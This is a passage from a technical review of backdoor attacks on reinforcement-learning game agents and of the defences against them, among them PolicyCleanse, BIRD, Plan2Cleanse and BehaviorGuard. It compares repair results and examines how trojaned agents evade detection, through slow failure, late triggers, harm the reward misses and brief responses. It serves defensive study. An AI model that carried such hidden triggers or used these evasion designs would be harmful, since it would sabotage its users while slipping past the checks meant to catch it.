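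The loss used in behaviour cloning helps explain why normal games leave the failing policy in place. If fine-tuning uses the same loss as the original cloning, it minimises

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{(s,a)\,\in\,\text{normal games}} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(s),\, a\big)$$

where ℓ is the distance between the network's action and the recorded one. The network has already learned from games like these, so the loss is small from the start and there is little pressure to change anything. No term in the sum penalises a bad action after the trigger, because the trigger hardly ever appears in the recordings. The losing behaviour can weaken only as a side effect, when an adjustment for normal play happens to alter weights that both behaviours share.

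Wang and colleagues suggest much the same reason. They think fine-tuning strengthens the winning policy but cannot make the agent forget the failing one, because the trigger seldom appears in normal games. When they trained for another 500 epochs on the same games, the win rate stayed within about 1% of its earlier value.

### Correcting the losing games

PolicyCleanse adds those situations to the training data. By the end of detection, the defender has recordings of games in which a pseudo-trigger made the agent collapse. Guo and colleagues replace each of the agent's actions in these recordings with the one that leads to the highest later reward:

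$$a_n^{*} = \arg\max_{a_n} \; \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^{k} R_T(s_{n+k},\, a_{n+k})$$

Here n is the step being corrected, a* is the corrected action, and k counts the steps after n. The search starts in the exact state recorded at step n, and all later states and actions come from the search itself.

Suppose a humanoid sees a pseudo-trigger, throws its weight backwards at step 15 and hits the ground at step 25 (these timings are invented).

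1. The defender returns the simulator to the recorded state at step 15.
2. A reinforcement-learning search plays on from there many times, trying different actions for the agent at step 15 and afterwards.
3. The search compares the returns. Counting only the upright term over the next 50 steps, with a discount factor of 0.995, the recorded play earns about −124. A continuation in which the agent stays on its feet earns about +222.
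4. The defender takes the first action of the best continuation, writes it into the recording at step 15 and discards the rest.
5. The defender then restores the recorded state at step 16, in which the agent has already thrown its weight backwards, and repeats the search.

Because of the last step, a corrected recording is a series of positions on the way to a fall, each paired with the best available response, rather than a game that anyone could play from beginning to end. This should be useful practice for an agent that still stumbles a little after the trigger. The agent presumably learns less from the final positions, since no action can prevent the fall by then.

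Guo and colleagues mention that defenders who have a clean agent for the same game can show it each recorded state and copy its action, without any search. But a defender with a good clean agent has little reason to repair a trojaned one.

Finally, the defender retrains the trojaned agent by behaviour cloning on a mix of corrected games and normal games that the agent has played itself. The training data now includes competent actions that follow a pseudo-trigger, so the network must learn to play well even when its memory holds something like the trigger. The normal games preserve its ordinary skill.

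### What the unlearning gains

Guo and colleagues compared their repair method, unlearning, with the fine-tuning of Wang and colleagues, using the same number of samples for both. Unlearning produced a win rate at least 3 percentage points higher in all four games. Both methods improved the agent substantially in You Shall Not Pass and in Run to Goal with ants.

If each win rate came from 1,000 games and was near 40%, chance alone would produce a gap of 3 points or more about one time in six. Unlearning's lead in every game is better evidence than the size of the smallest gap. The baseline is a bigger problem, because fine-tuning gained as much as 15 points in one study and almost nothing in another. An advantage over fine-tuning is therefore a poor measure of how much of the backdoor remains. Using equal numbers of samples also doesn't account for the extra work of unlearning, which needs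 a search in the simulator for each corrected action.

In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues varied the number of pseudo-triggers in the training mix. They trained one randomly chosen trojaned agent for 20 epochs, then measured its win rate, averaged over 10 runs, against an opponent that performed the planted trigger. More pseudo-triggers generally raised the win rate. In the humanoid games, 1,500 were enough for the best result, but for ants the win rate declined beyond 1,000.

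The paper does not explain the decline. One possible cause is that the ant's mix contained too many corrected games, which may have left too little ordinary play to learn from. The ant's mix contained 10,000 normal games and the humanoids' mix 100,000, so if each pseudo-trigger supplies one corrected game, the ant had one for every 10 normal games at its turning point, while the humanoids had one for every 67. Another possibility is that the ant's pseudo-triggers resemble the planted trigger less closely, so that adding more of them trains the agent on the wrong movements. A defender cannot find the best number of pseudo-triggers by trial, because testing each number requires the planted trigger.

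Repairing an agent takes about two hours with parallel computation, not counting the time needed to find the pseudo-triggers. A humanoid probing policy usually needs about two and a half hours to find its first, so finding 1,500 in separate training runs would take about 160 days on one graphics card. Guo and colleagues therefore presumably replayed successful probing policies many times, which gives a slightly different game each time because the policy draws its actions at random. If they did, the 1,500 pseudo-triggers are variations on a much smaller number of movements.

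Chen and colleagues independently retested unlearning. In Run to Goal with humanoids, unlearning raised the win rate under the trigger from 34.7% to 39.7%. A clean agent won 47.0% against the same kind of opponent, so the repair recovered about 41% of the loss. The repaired ant won 40.3% of its games. Chen and colleagues retrained on only 50,000 state-action pairs, to match the simulation budget of their own method. The 100,000 normal games in the original experiment would contain millions of such pairs, so the retest may understate what unlearning can do with more data.

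Plan2Cleanse leaves the trojaned network unchanged and corrects its actions during the game. Whenever the opponent's action is close to a known trigger action, it simulates about 500 continuations a few steps ahead and plays the action with the best predicted return. With this replanning, the trojaned humanoid won 53.3% of its games and the trojaned ant won 31.3%, which was better than unlearning for the humanoid but worse for the ant.

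The humanoid result is higher than the clean agent's 47.0%, so part of the gain must come from the extra lookahead, which could improve any agent's play, and not from cancelling the backdoor. Replanning needs no access to the network's parameters, but it needs a simulator that runs during the game, and each corrected action takes about 2,000 simulated steps in these games. The backdoor also stays in the network, where any trigger that the search missed can still activate it.

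Chen and colleagues found a larger difference between replanning and unlearning on the simulated mobile-phone network. Replanning kept the average data rate above 11.5 gigabytes per second in all settings, close to the clean controller's 12.1. Unlearning recovered less, and fell further behind as the backdoor became less responsive. This fits their detection results, since a probing policy that rarely sets off the backdoor leaves few losing games to correct.

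### Resetting neurons before retraining

BIRD's repair starts from the perturbation that its detector recovers. Chen, Guo and colleagues first retrained the agent with this perturbation present, under the true reward. The agent learned to cope with the perturbation but still failed when the planted trigger appeared. They also varied the perturbation during training, for example by adding random noise. The planted trigger lost its effect only when the recovered perturbation was very similar to it, and retraining often damaged the agent's normal play.

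Their solution relies on the idea that a backdoor works as a shortcut through the network, a small group of neurons that connects the trigger to the bad action. Two different triggers that cause the same failure might share part of that shortcut. When they compared the neurons that responded most strongly to the recovered trigger and to the planted one, they found a large overlap. The repair therefore has three stages:

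1. Show the agent the recovered perturbation and record how strongly each neuron responds.
2. Select the 10 to 30 neurons with the strongest responses and set their weights to zero. Chen, Guo and colleagues choose the number for each agent by checking how well the first few iterations of retraining go.
3. Retrain the whole network with PPO in an environment where the perturbation appears periodically, using the true reward.

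A limit on how far the policy may change protects normal play during the third stage:

$$\max_{\phi}\; \eta(\pi_\phi, \Delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\phi(s)\,\|\,\pi'(s)\big) \le \epsilon_1$$

Here η(π_φ, Δ) is the retrained agent's expected return with the perturbation Δ present, and π′ is the original trojaned policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Retraining keeps the agent close to π′ because that policy plays well until something triggers it. The program calculates the divergence only on normal states, because a strict limit in triggered states would preserve the losing behaviour.

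Chen, Guo and colleagues repaired five trojaned agents for each of three games and measured win rates over 1,000 games. The table shows the averages before and after the repair.

| Game | Win rate without the trigger | Win rate with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 52.8% → 48.2% | 16.5% → 46.7% |
| Sumo | 28.9% → 27.2% | 11.2% → 25.1% |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.7% → 44.2% | 22.5% → 43.1% |

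The repair recovers 76% to 83% of the wins lost to the trigger. The trigger lowered the win rate by 18 to 36 percentage points before the repair and by at most 2.1 points afterwards. Most of the remaining loss comes from weaker play in general, since the repaired agents also win less often without the trigger.

If opponents rarely use the trigger, this loss of performance affects almost every game. The repaired ant has a higher average win rate than the original only if opponents use the trigger in more than about 21% of games. This threshold is 13% for You Shall Not Pass and 11% for Sumo. But a user who fears sabotage would care more about the worst case, which the repair clearly improves.

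The reset accounts for more than half of the gain in You Shall Not Pass. Retraining alone raised the agents' win rate under the trigger by 13.0 percentage points, to 29.5%, and adding the reset raised it by another 17.2, to 46.7%. Chen, Guo and colleagues report this comparison for no other competitive game. In the Atari game Q*bert, agents retrained without the reset scored zero under the trigger, down from 150 points before any repair.

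An attacker who knew about the reset could try to prevent any neurons from responding unusually strongly. Chen, Guo and colleagues simulated this in another Atari game, Space Invaders, by penalising large weights while training the backdoor. The repair still raised the average score under the trigger from 170 to 512, compared with 582 for the unrepaired agent in normal play. *Investigating the Plasticity Interventions’ Impact on Backdoor Threats in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides some indirect support for the idea of a shortcut. It reports that most of the interventions it examined, which aim to keep a network able to learn, weaken backdoors, partly by disrupting activation pathways. It does not test BIRD's reset on these games.

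### Removing the pseudo-trigger and removing the planted one

All of these repairs except fine-tuning depend on something the defender has found, but they are meant to protect the agent from the trigger the attacker chose. BIRD's failed first attempt shows that a repair can work against what the defender found and still fail against the attacker's trigger. PolicyCleanse retrains without a reset, so it could have the same weakness.

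The gap may be smaller for PolicyCleanse. An opponent can perform a pseudo-trigger, which is not guaranteed for BIRD's perturbation, and Guo and colleagues train on many pseudo-triggers rather than one. In their earlier experiment, trojaned agents also responded to actions that only resembled the trigger, so a correction for one movement may carry over to similar ones. The 29.5% from BIRD without the reset therefore does not predict the result for PolicyCleanse.

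The partial recovery in the retest is still what one would expect if the pseudo-triggers only partly overlapped with the planted trigger, but poor corrections or too little training data could produce the same result. A researcher could tell these explanations apart by playing the repaired agent against both kinds of trigger. If it lost only to the planted one, the difference between the triggers would be the likely cause. If it lost to both, the retraining itself would have failed. Guo and colleagues describe tests against the planted trigger only.

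In practice, a defender does not know the planted trigger and so cannot test the repaired agent with it. The defender can instead train new probing policies against the repaired agent, as the Go researchers trained new adversaries against their retrained programs. Finding a new pseudo-trigger would show that the repair was incomplete. Finding none would be weaker evidence that the repair worked, because probing fails on many seeds even when the backdoor is intact. Guo and colleagues do not report running their detector again after the repair.

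The two approaches could be combined, though no source reports trying this. The defender would reset the neurons that respond most strongly to a pseudo-trigger, then retrain the agent by behavioural cloning on corrected and normal games. This would avoid BIRD's need for a value network and might make the repair less dependent on the pseudo-trigger exactly matching the real one.

### Which results are comparable

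The fairest comparisons are within a single study. Chen, Guo and colleagues apply fine-tuning and BIRD to the same five agents per game, and Guo and colleagues give fine-tuning and unlearning the same number of samples. Chen and colleagues give unlearning and replanning interaction budgets of a similar order of magnitude, although the methods use them differently.

Comparisons between studies are much less reliable. Run to Goal with ants is the only game with a published win rate for every repair:

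| Repair | Win rate under the trigger | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 39.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning | 21.5% | Chen, Guo and colleagues |
| Unlearning (PolicyCleanse) | 40.3% | Chen and colleagues |
| Replanning (Plan2Cleanse) | 31.3% | Chen and colleagues |
| Neuron reset and retraining (BIRD) | 43.1% | Chen, Guo and colleagues |

The two results for fine-tuning differ by 17.5 points, more than the gap between any two of the other methods, so the table is a weak basis for ranking BIRD slightly ahead of unlearning and unlearning barely ahead of fine-tuning. The studies used separately trained trojaned agents and may also have presented the trigger differently. Chen, Guo and colleagues write that they add the planted trigger to every state when they test a repair, but elsewhere they describe the trigger in these games as a sequence of actions at the start.

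Published repair results can also be hard to reproduce. Chen and colleagues tried to include SHINE, a 2024 defence that reconstructs triggers and retrains the agent, in their Atari experiments. They used its official code and corresponded with its first author, but could not match its published performance.

None of these studies reports repairing an agent with two different planted triggers, and Chen, Guo and colleagues explicitly assume one backdoor per agent. The defender retrains the agent on an approximation of the planted trigger, so the planted trigger is new to the repaired agent only to the extent that it differs from that approximation.

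A second trigger could be considerably harder to remove, though this is a deduction that no source has tested. The probing policy would tend to find whichever trigger was easier to set off, so most of the recorded losses would involve that one. Cloning on the corrected games would leave the other trigger largely untouched, for the same reason that normal games leave the first one in place. BIRD's reset might weaken both if they shared a shortcut. A researcher could test whether the second trigger survives by planting two unlike triggers, repairing the agent with pseudo-triggers for one, and measuring its win rate under the other.

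## What the defence assumes about triggers

PolicyCleanse can find a backdoor only if the backdoor behaves in certain ways. Guo and colleagues state some of these conditions themselves, and the rest follow from how the test works:

1. Movements that resemble the trigger also work, so the probing policy can approach it gradually.
2. The trigger, or enough of it, fits into the first few steps of a game.
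3. Standing still is not the trigger.
4. A triggered agent fails quickly and by a wide margin.
5. The agent keeps failing after the trigger has ended.
6. The harm lowers the reward that the defender measures.

### Movements close to the trigger

Guo and colleagues saw the failure rate fall smoothly when they altered the planted trigger. In the February 2022 version of the paper, they treat this smooth fall as a general property of trojaned agents.

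This matters because of how the probing policy learns. Write f(a) for the chance that an action sequence a makes the suspect agent collapse. The probing policy draws its actions at random, so its chance of success is an average over the sequences it might play:

$$P_{\text{success}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[f(a)\right]$$

This average changes smoothly with the policy's parameters θ even if f is all or nothing, so the policy could in principle learn an exact trigger. But it has to succeed by accident a few times first. A humanoid's performing phase consists of 170 numbers (17 joints over 10 steps). Even if the backdoor only required each number to lie in the correct half of its range, a random sequence would succeed about once in 10⁵¹ attempts, and the policy would never have a success to learn from.

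The actual backdoors seem far less strict. In the retest by Chen and colleagues, random actions set off a trojaned humanoid on 3.0% of seeds, which corresponds to about one game in 33,000 if all seeds are alike. The trained policy succeeded on far more seeds, so it must have learned from partial results. It may have been approaching the planted trigger or have found a more general weakness in the agent.

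The smoothness experiment is limited because it starts at the planted trigger and moves outwards, while the probing policy starts elsewhere and has to search for the trigger. A failure rate that declines gently near the trigger could still be zero everywhere the policy starts.

Guo and colleagues report no test on an agent built to ignore near misses. The closest evidence comes from the simulated mobile-phone network, where PolicyCleanse found triggers on only 12.1% of seeds when the backdoor rarely responded. A selective backdoor may also be harder for the agent to learn. In the video game Pong, Liu and colleagues trained agents to respond to different three-step triggers. They responded 65.1% of the time when the trigger was three upward moves by the opponent, but only 14.5% when it was two upward moves and then a downward one, an irregular sequence that a defender is less likely to hit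 by chance.

### Triggers that come late in the game

Even if a partial copy of the trigger is enough, the necessary part has to fit into the performing phase, which is the first 10 steps against a humanoid or the first 40 against an ant.

The original attack already departs from this pattern in Sumo, where Wang and colleagues delayed the trigger until about step 60. PolicyCleanse's test of a humanoid is over by then, but it can still catch the backdoor if the agent also responds to an earlier trigger. The delay is meant to avoid a tie under Sumo's contact rule, which does not matter to a detector that counts falls.

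The successful detections in Sumo are poor evidence that the trojaned agents Guo and colleagues built recognised an early trigger. These agents often fell when their opponent did anything unusual, which could also explain why they collapsed in the first 60 steps.

A backdoor that responds only in the middle of a game would be a more serious problem. A Sumo agent observes the time left, and a Run to Goal agent can roughly judge the stage of the game from the distance to the line. If an agent had seen the trigger only late in its recorded games, it might learn to respond only in positions typical of that stage. No source tests this, but backdoors can respond to triggers after the opening. Liu and colleagues started triggers at random moments during play, and in two of three games their agents with an LSTM responded to 83% to 91% of them.

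A defender could let two ordinary policies play for a while, save the state of the simulator along with the suspect agent's memory, and begin the performing phase from there. This keeps the performing phase short, which helps to avoid false alarms, but each starting time needs its own set of training runs. Testing 10 starting times with 60 seeds each takes 600 runs. Guo and colleagues report a training time of 381 minutes for a humanoid. If that figure covers one seed, the 600 runs would take 159 days on a single graphics card.

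### When standing still is the trigger

If the trigger is standing still, an ant's comparison games against a motionless opponent also activate the backdoor. The following calculation estimates, by deduction from invented numbers, how much of this contamination the threshold can tolerate.

Suppose that a healthy ant earns 100 points on average in a comparison game, with a standard deviation of 6, and that a collapsed ant earns 40, with a standard deviation of 10. The alarm threshold, four scaled median absolute deviations below the median, depends on how many of the comparison games end in a collapse:

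| Comparison games with a collapse | Highest return that raises an alarm | Chance that a collapsed ant raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | Nearly 100% |
| 25% | 60 | 98% |
| 40% | 25 | 7% |
| 60% | −65 | Nearly 0% |
| All | 0 | Nearly 0% |

The method tolerates some contamination, but with these numbers the detector misses half of all collapses when slightly more than a third of the comparison games are contaminated. It misses them because the spread grows quickly when the results fall into two separate groups, even though the median hardly moves at first. The larger spread is also why the threshold is lower at 60% contamination than when every game ends in a collapse.

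The share of contaminated games could easily be large. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a trojaned ant won only 5.0% of its games when the opponent stood still for 100 steps, and an opponent that never moves shows the trigger for at least that long. However, the ant needs time to recognise the trigger, so its total over the first 50 steps might fall less than in the example.

Humanoids do not have this problem, because the detector only checks for a fall. The probing policy also stands still for 50 steps during the observing phase, so it would perform such a trigger regardless of what it did before. A humanoid with this backdoor should therefore be unusually easy to detect.

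The paper's appendix describes comparison games with an inactive opponent, but its main text refers to an inactive suspect agent. An agent that does nothing cannot react to a trigger, so the main text's version would avoid the contamination. Guo and colleagues probably did not use that version, though. Some of their trojaned ants stand still when triggered, and under it these would have earned about as much as the motionless ants in the comparison, or more if they had already moved closer to the line. The detector could hardly have flagged them, yet Guo and colleagues report that it identified them all.

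Using a comparison opponent that acts at random, as Chen and colleagues did, removes most of the problem. Their results imply that, if all seeds are alike, random actions set off an ant's backdoor in about one game in 1,100, far too rarely to affect a median or the spread around it. The fixed threshold in the February 2022 version also avoids contamination.

### Agents that fail slowly

The slow-failing agents that Guo and colleagues built represent an attacker who knows how the detector works. They built one for each of the four games, and all four escaped detection, even when the probing policy trained for up to 5,000 iterations, twice as many as in the main trial.

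In exchange, the attack lost at least 19.6% of its effectiveness. In Run to Goal with ants, You Shall Not Pass and Sumo, the triggered agents failed about as often as a benign agent does without a trigger.

In those three games, the detector missed a backdoor that had little effect. Run to Goal with humanoids is the important exception, because Guo and colleagues do not describe the remaining effect there as close to normal. That result comes from a single agent, so it proves that evasion is possible but does not show how often it would succeed.

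An agent that fails slowly may also outlast the short observing phase. In the original attack, a failing humanoid took 54 steps on average to lose in Run to Goal. Across all four games, the slow-failing agents took 14% to 59% longer. The delay in Run to Goal alone is unknown, but that range would raise the average to between 61 and 85 steps, and the test ends at step 60. A longer observing phase might catch such an agent with little extra effort, but Guo and colleagues do not report trying one against the slow-failing agents.

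The paper argues that the drawbacks of a slower backdoor would deter attackers, since it does less damage and gives a person supervising the agent more time to notice the failure and take control. The paper includes no experiment with human supervisors, and for the Run to Goal humanoid the extra time would be at most about 31 steps.

The argument about lost effectiveness depends on how many users test their agents. Suppose PolicyCleanse always catches the standard backdoor and never catches the slow one. If a share q of users run the test, the standard attack keeps 1 − q of its expected effect. If the slow version is weaker by a share L, it keeps 1 − L. The attacker does better with the slow version when

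$$q > L$$

With L at 19.6%, the slow version becomes the better choice once about one user in five runs the test. In the games where almost nothing of the attack remains, L is close to 1 and the deterrent works at almost any level of testing. A penalty for being caught would make the slow version more attractive, but this simple model ignores it.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to this kind of attack, and that a more advanced one might evade it without losing effectiveness. Their experiment covers only one way of slowing the failure, so other designs might lose less effectiveness than the one they measured.

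### Agents that return to normal play

A BackdooRL agent is meant to go on losing until the game is over. The supply-chain backdoor that Liu and colleagues published in May 2025 has a much shorter effect. If the trigger ends just before step i, and the attacker has chosen g harmful actions, the agent's policy is

$$\pi(s_t) = \begin{cases} a^b_{t-i+1} & \text{if } i \le t < i+g \\ \pi_{\text{std}}(s_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

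where the actions aᵇ are the planted response and π_std is ordinary play. By default, the opponent does nothing for four steps, and the agent then performs four set actions. In Pong it moves its paddle down four times. In Boxing, and in Surround, where players have to avoid crashing, it does nothing for four steps.

Liu and colleagues tested these three Atari games with two learning algorithms and two kinds of network. The table gives their results for PPO, with a 3% chance of starting a trigger during training. The feed-forward network has no memory, but its input is the last ten frames, which can contain a whole four-step trigger. The last three columns show the agent's average return when triggers make up 0%, 10% or 30% of the opponent's steps.

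| Game | Network | Triggers that work | Return at 0% | Return at 10% | Return at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Feed-forward | 34.4% | 15.3 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| Pong | LSTM | 48.0% | 14.1 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Boxing | Feed-forward | 35.0% | 87.6 | 69.4 | 57.1 |
| Boxing | LSTM | 91.3% | 82.6 | 67.9 | 13.1 |
| Surround | Feed-forward | 67.3% | 8.9 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Surround | LSTM | 83.2% | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 |

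The paper's headline figures, a response rate above 90% and a loss of more than 80% of the return, are its strongest results, and they require an opponent that repeats the trigger throughout the game. A single trigger reduces the agent's return only slightly, which is a problem for a detector that provokes the agent briefly and then waits.

If the probing policy completed a trigger at the end of a 10-step performing phase, the planted response would occupy 4 of the 50 observed steps, and the agent would play normally for the other 46. Results from Boxing give a rough idea of how much the score would drop. A match lasted about 530 steps during training, so an opponent that spends 10% of its time on triggers performs about 13 of them. The feed-forward agent loses 18.2 points in such a match, or about 1.4 per trigger, and it normally earns about 8 points in 50 steps. If points arrive at random,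 the standard deviation over 50 steps would be nearly 3. A drop of 1.4 points is well within that variation, and an alarm set at four standard deviations would go off only if the agent lost points overall.

PolicyCleanse might still catch the default version by accident. Its probing policy does nothing for 50 steps, long enough to show the four-step trigger 12 times in a row. The agent could then keep making bad moves for much of the observing phase. But if the defender also measured normal play against a motionless opponent, the comparison games would contain the same bad moves and hide the effect. The observing phase would not repeat a trigger that involves movement.

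A brief response is more dangerous in a game where one mistake is irreversible. Four bad steps might make a running humanoid fall, and PolicyCleanse would then detect a lasting failure even though the agent had returned to its normal policy. This is a guess, because Liu and colleagues did not use the games of Bansal and colleagues. They did test a simple pushing game with continuous actions, in which 78.0% of triggers worked. The backdoor also worsened normal play in that game. Without triggers, the backdoored agent's average return was −42.7, compared with −24.4 for a clean agent, so ordinary testing might have revealed a problem.

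An attacker who controls the whole of training, rather than using the supply-chain route, can also choose a short response. Liu and colleagues used the BackdooRL method to plant the same four-step response in a Boxing agent, and it responded to 93.6% of triggers. A longer response was not clearly better for the attacker. In Surround, an eight-step response worked 67.4% of the time, compared with 83.2% for the four-step response, and did less damage when the opponent spent 20% of its steps on triggers.

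Liu and colleagues tested one defence, fine-tuning the agent on games against normal opponents, and did not test any detection method. After 128,000 steps of fine-tuning, the Surround agent still responded to 69.5% of triggers, down from 83.2%. Its return was 9.4 without triggers and 3.1 when the opponent used them for 30% of its steps. Liu and colleagues list the first version of PolicyCleanse among the defences that future work should try, so it is not yet known whether PolicyCleanse can find this backdoor.

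They also consider the backdoor hard to detect from how often the agent chooses each action, though their own figures leave some room for doubt. In Surround, a normal agent chose one action 28% of the time and a backdoored agent chose it 37%. A defender could easily measure a gap of nine percentage points over a few thousand steps. But two clean agents from separate training runs might differ as much, and the defender would need several clean agents to find out.

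### Harm that the reward does not record

A low reward is a good sign of a BackdooRL backdoor because the attacker trains the failing policy to get a low reward. An attacker with a different aim would have no reason to choose a failure that shows up so clearly in the reward.

In Run to Goal, for example, a backdoored agent could slow down slightly when triggered and so let a particular opponent win a close race. It would lose very little reward before the finish, and a humanoid would not fall. The large penalty for defeat would come only at the end of the game, long after the test was over. This example is hypothetical, but it requires only that the attacker cares about who wins, not how badly the agent plays.

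The definition used by Liu and colleagues allows for this, since it requires only that the agent perform certain actions after the trigger. In their main experiments, they chose actions that would do as much damage as possible, but one side experiment produced agents whose response barely affected the return. They varied when the opponent showed the trigger during training, and the agents learned to respond mainly when doing so did not reduce their return. More than 80% of triggers worked during training, but only 12% to 26% worked in later play. In three of the four Pong agents, the return fell by no more than 10% even when the opponent spent 30% of its steps on triggers, compared with 34% to 74% in the standard experiments.

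Liu and colleagues regard this as a failed attack because they wanted to make the agent lose. But the backdoor still exists, and a detector that relies on rewards has almost nothing to measure. Whether such a backdoor matters depends on the task. A paddle moving down at a harmless moment doesn't matter, but the reward function of a trading program or a vehicle may leave out things its owner cares about, and an attacker could choose actions that affect those things.

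The defender can replace the reward with any other quantity the simulator records, such as the distance to other vehicles or the price paid in a trade, and train the probing policy to make that quantity worse. This extends the test only to harms the defender has thought of in advance. Each added quantity also needs its own threshold and its own trials on clean agents, because it raises the chance of a false alarm.

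## Team games: one opponent, several agents

PolicyCleanse provokes a single suspect agent and measures that agent's reward. In a team game, several agents cooperate and usually receive one shared reward. The backdoor may be in one member or in several. Each member also sees only part of the game, so it can miss what an opponent does.

The team's reward, r(s, a₁, …, aₙ), depends on the state s and the actions of all n agents. Most experiments below use the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles in which each agent controls one unit and sees other units only within a limited range. The team earns points for damaging and killing enemy units and for winning. The game's built-in scripts normally control the enemy.

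### One member that triggers its teammates

The trigger comes from an opponent in *BackdooRL*, but from a teammate in *Backdoor Attacks on Multiagent Collaborative Systems* (Chen, Qiu and Zhang, 2022). One team member, the adversary, works for the attacker, and its actions set off backdoors in all of its teammates. A teammate that cannot see the adversary will not react, and frequent trigger actions are easier to notice. The adversary therefore learns to perform trigger actions when they are likely to change what its teammates observe.

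Chen, Qiu and Zhang compared three kinds of team on three SMAC maps: a clean team, a team of clean agents plus the adversary, and a team of backdoored agents plus the adversary. The table gives average returns over 128 games in which the adversary could perform trigger actions.

| Map | Team size | Clean team | Adversary with clean teammates | Adversary with trojaned teammates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
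| 3s_vs_3z | 3 | 18.71 | 6.88 | 0.05 |
| 8m | 8 | 18.65 | 8.90 | 0.66 |
| MMM, adversary is a marauder | 10 | 19.20 | 7.21 | 0.77 |
| MMM, adversary is a medivac | 10 | 19.18 | 12.26 | 1.11 |

When the adversary cooperated, the trojaned teams scored within 0.35 points of the clean ones, so ordinary testing would not expose them.

When its teammates are clean, one misbehaving member lowers the team's return by 6.9 to 12.0 points, which is 38% to 65% of the drop in the fully trojaned teams. A defender therefore cannot treat a large drop in the team's return as proof that the other members have a backdoor.

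The attack's success depends on how much the adversary's role affects its teammates. When the adversary was a marine, one of seven in the ten-unit team, it barely changed what its teammates observed, and the attack did no better than an adapted version of BackdooRL. On the other maps, the adapted BackdooRL kept a high win rate without the trigger but failed less often with it. Chen, Qiu and Zhang think the adapted version's trigger actions changed the teammates' observations too little. Ten trigger actions worked better than five, which fits this explanation.

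The preprint tests no defence. The abstract of the journal version, *Action-Perturbation Backdoor Attacks on Partially Observable Multiagent Systems* (2026), mentions a study of defences without naming any.

### One trojaned member that brings down the team

*BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) puts the backdoor in one agent and leaves its teammates clean. An enemy unit triggers the backdoor by moving in a certain pattern near that agent for four or five steps. For the next 20 or 40 steps, depending on the map, the backdoored agent misbehaves in ways that mislead its teammates.

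They attacked teams trained with three common algorithms (VDN, QMIX and MAPPO) on maps with three, five and eight agents.

| Map and team size | Algorithm | Win rate, clean team | Win rate, no trigger | Win rate, trigger | Return lost under the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m (3) | VDN | 97.4% | 95.5% | 0% | 86.1% |
| 3m (3) | QMIX | 98.3% | 95.2% | 0% | 88.5% |
| 3m (3) | MAPPO | 97.5% | 94.1% | 13.2% | 69.9% |
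| 2s3z (5) | VDN | 95.1% | 93.6% | 4.3% | 49.4% |
| 2s3z (5) | QMIX | 95.9% | 92.8% | 1.9% | 50.2% |
| 2s3z (5) | MAPPO | 97.9% | 90.8% | 16.7% | 41.3% |
| 8m (8) | VDN | 95.6% | 93.7% | 3.1% | 48.6% |
| 8m (8) | QMIX | 96.8% | 93.5% | 4.6% | 51.0% |
| 8m (8) | MAPPO | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% | 43.3% |

Fang and colleagues define attack success as the relative fall in the win rate, and they report falls of 81.1% to 100%. Without the trigger, the backdoored team's win rate is 1.5 to 7.1 percentage points below the clean team's, and its return is at most 3.8% lower.

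On the two larger maps, the triggered team loses nearly every game but keeps about half its usual return, because it still earns reward for the damage it does before losing. A defender who measures total reward would therefore see a much smaller drop than one who counts wins.

Recordings of games on 8m and 2s3z show how the sabotage works. The trojaned unit leaves the main fight but stays within its teammates' sight, and some of those teammates move into bad positions. The clean units stop concentrating their fire and move around more, and all of them die before the trojaned unit does.

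Fang and colleagues also tested Pursuit, in which eight agents try to surround ten evaders and an evader performs the trigger. They report reward curves for this game but no success rate. The clean agents earned less during the attack, and most of them did not recover quickly afterwards because they were out of position.

### Defences tested on teams

Fang and colleagues tried two methods designed for ordinary neural networks, activation clustering and spectral signatures, which look for triggered inputs in the network's internal activity. Neither could separate 950 triggered samples from 28,000 normal ones. They then ran BIRD on nine trojaned models, one for each combination of map and algorithm, and it detected two. They don't report testing BIRD on clean teams, so its false alarm rate here is unknown.

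BIRD had done much better when Chen, Guo and colleagues tested it on SMAC teams trained with QMIX and with another algorithm, COMA. For COMA, it correctly classified all five trojaned and all five clean policies. Its repair raised the win rate with the trigger present from 6.5% to 70.9% for QMIX and from 1.3% to 90.7% for COMA. Without the neuron reset, the repaired COMA teams won only 6.7% of these games.

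However, these triggers came from MARNet, an attack that changes the agents' observations directly. BIRD searches for that kind of change, so the results do not show whether it can find a trigger made of an opponent's movements. The two detections out of nine suggest that it often cannot, although Fang and colleagues used a different detection threshold from the original.

They discuss PolicyCleanse, Guo and colleagues' method, but did not test it. They expect most existing defences to fail because these assume that the harmful actions occur at the same time as the trigger. PolicyCleanse does not assume this, since it waits 50 steps after the probing policy has acted. That wait would cover all 20 or 40 steps of misbehaviour, so the delay between the trigger and the harmful actions should not by itself defeat the method.

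One defence from 2026 does address movement triggers in teams. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, monitor the agent while it plays instead of provoking it beforehand. The basic version computes a drift score at each step. It takes the probability that the agent gives to each possible action, subtracts that probability's mean in clean play, and divides by its standard deviation (plus a tiny constant, in case that is zero). If the results for K actions are z₁ to z_K, the score is half the sum of their squares:

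$$\text{drift} = \frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_K^2}{2}$$

If the score exceeds the 95th percentile of clean play for five steps in a row, the guard starts replacing the agent's action with a typical one, half of the time. If steps were independent, the chance of five false alarms in a row would be about one in three million. Consecutive steps in a game are usually similar, so the true chance is probably much higher.

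Yu and colleagues tested the guard on a team attack similar to BLAST. They measured the share of the lost performance that each defence recovered:

| Defence | Share of lost performance recovered |
|---|---|
| BehaviorGuard | 95.3% |
| SHINE | 84.0% |
| BIRD | 81.7% |

BIRD's 81.7% measures repair, so it is consistent with BIRD's poor record of detecting BLAST. BehaviorGuard's result is promising, but several of its researchers also worked on BLAST, and no independent group has repeated the test. BehaviorGuard also needs a record of clean play, and its researchers have not tested it against an attacker who tries to keep the drift score low.

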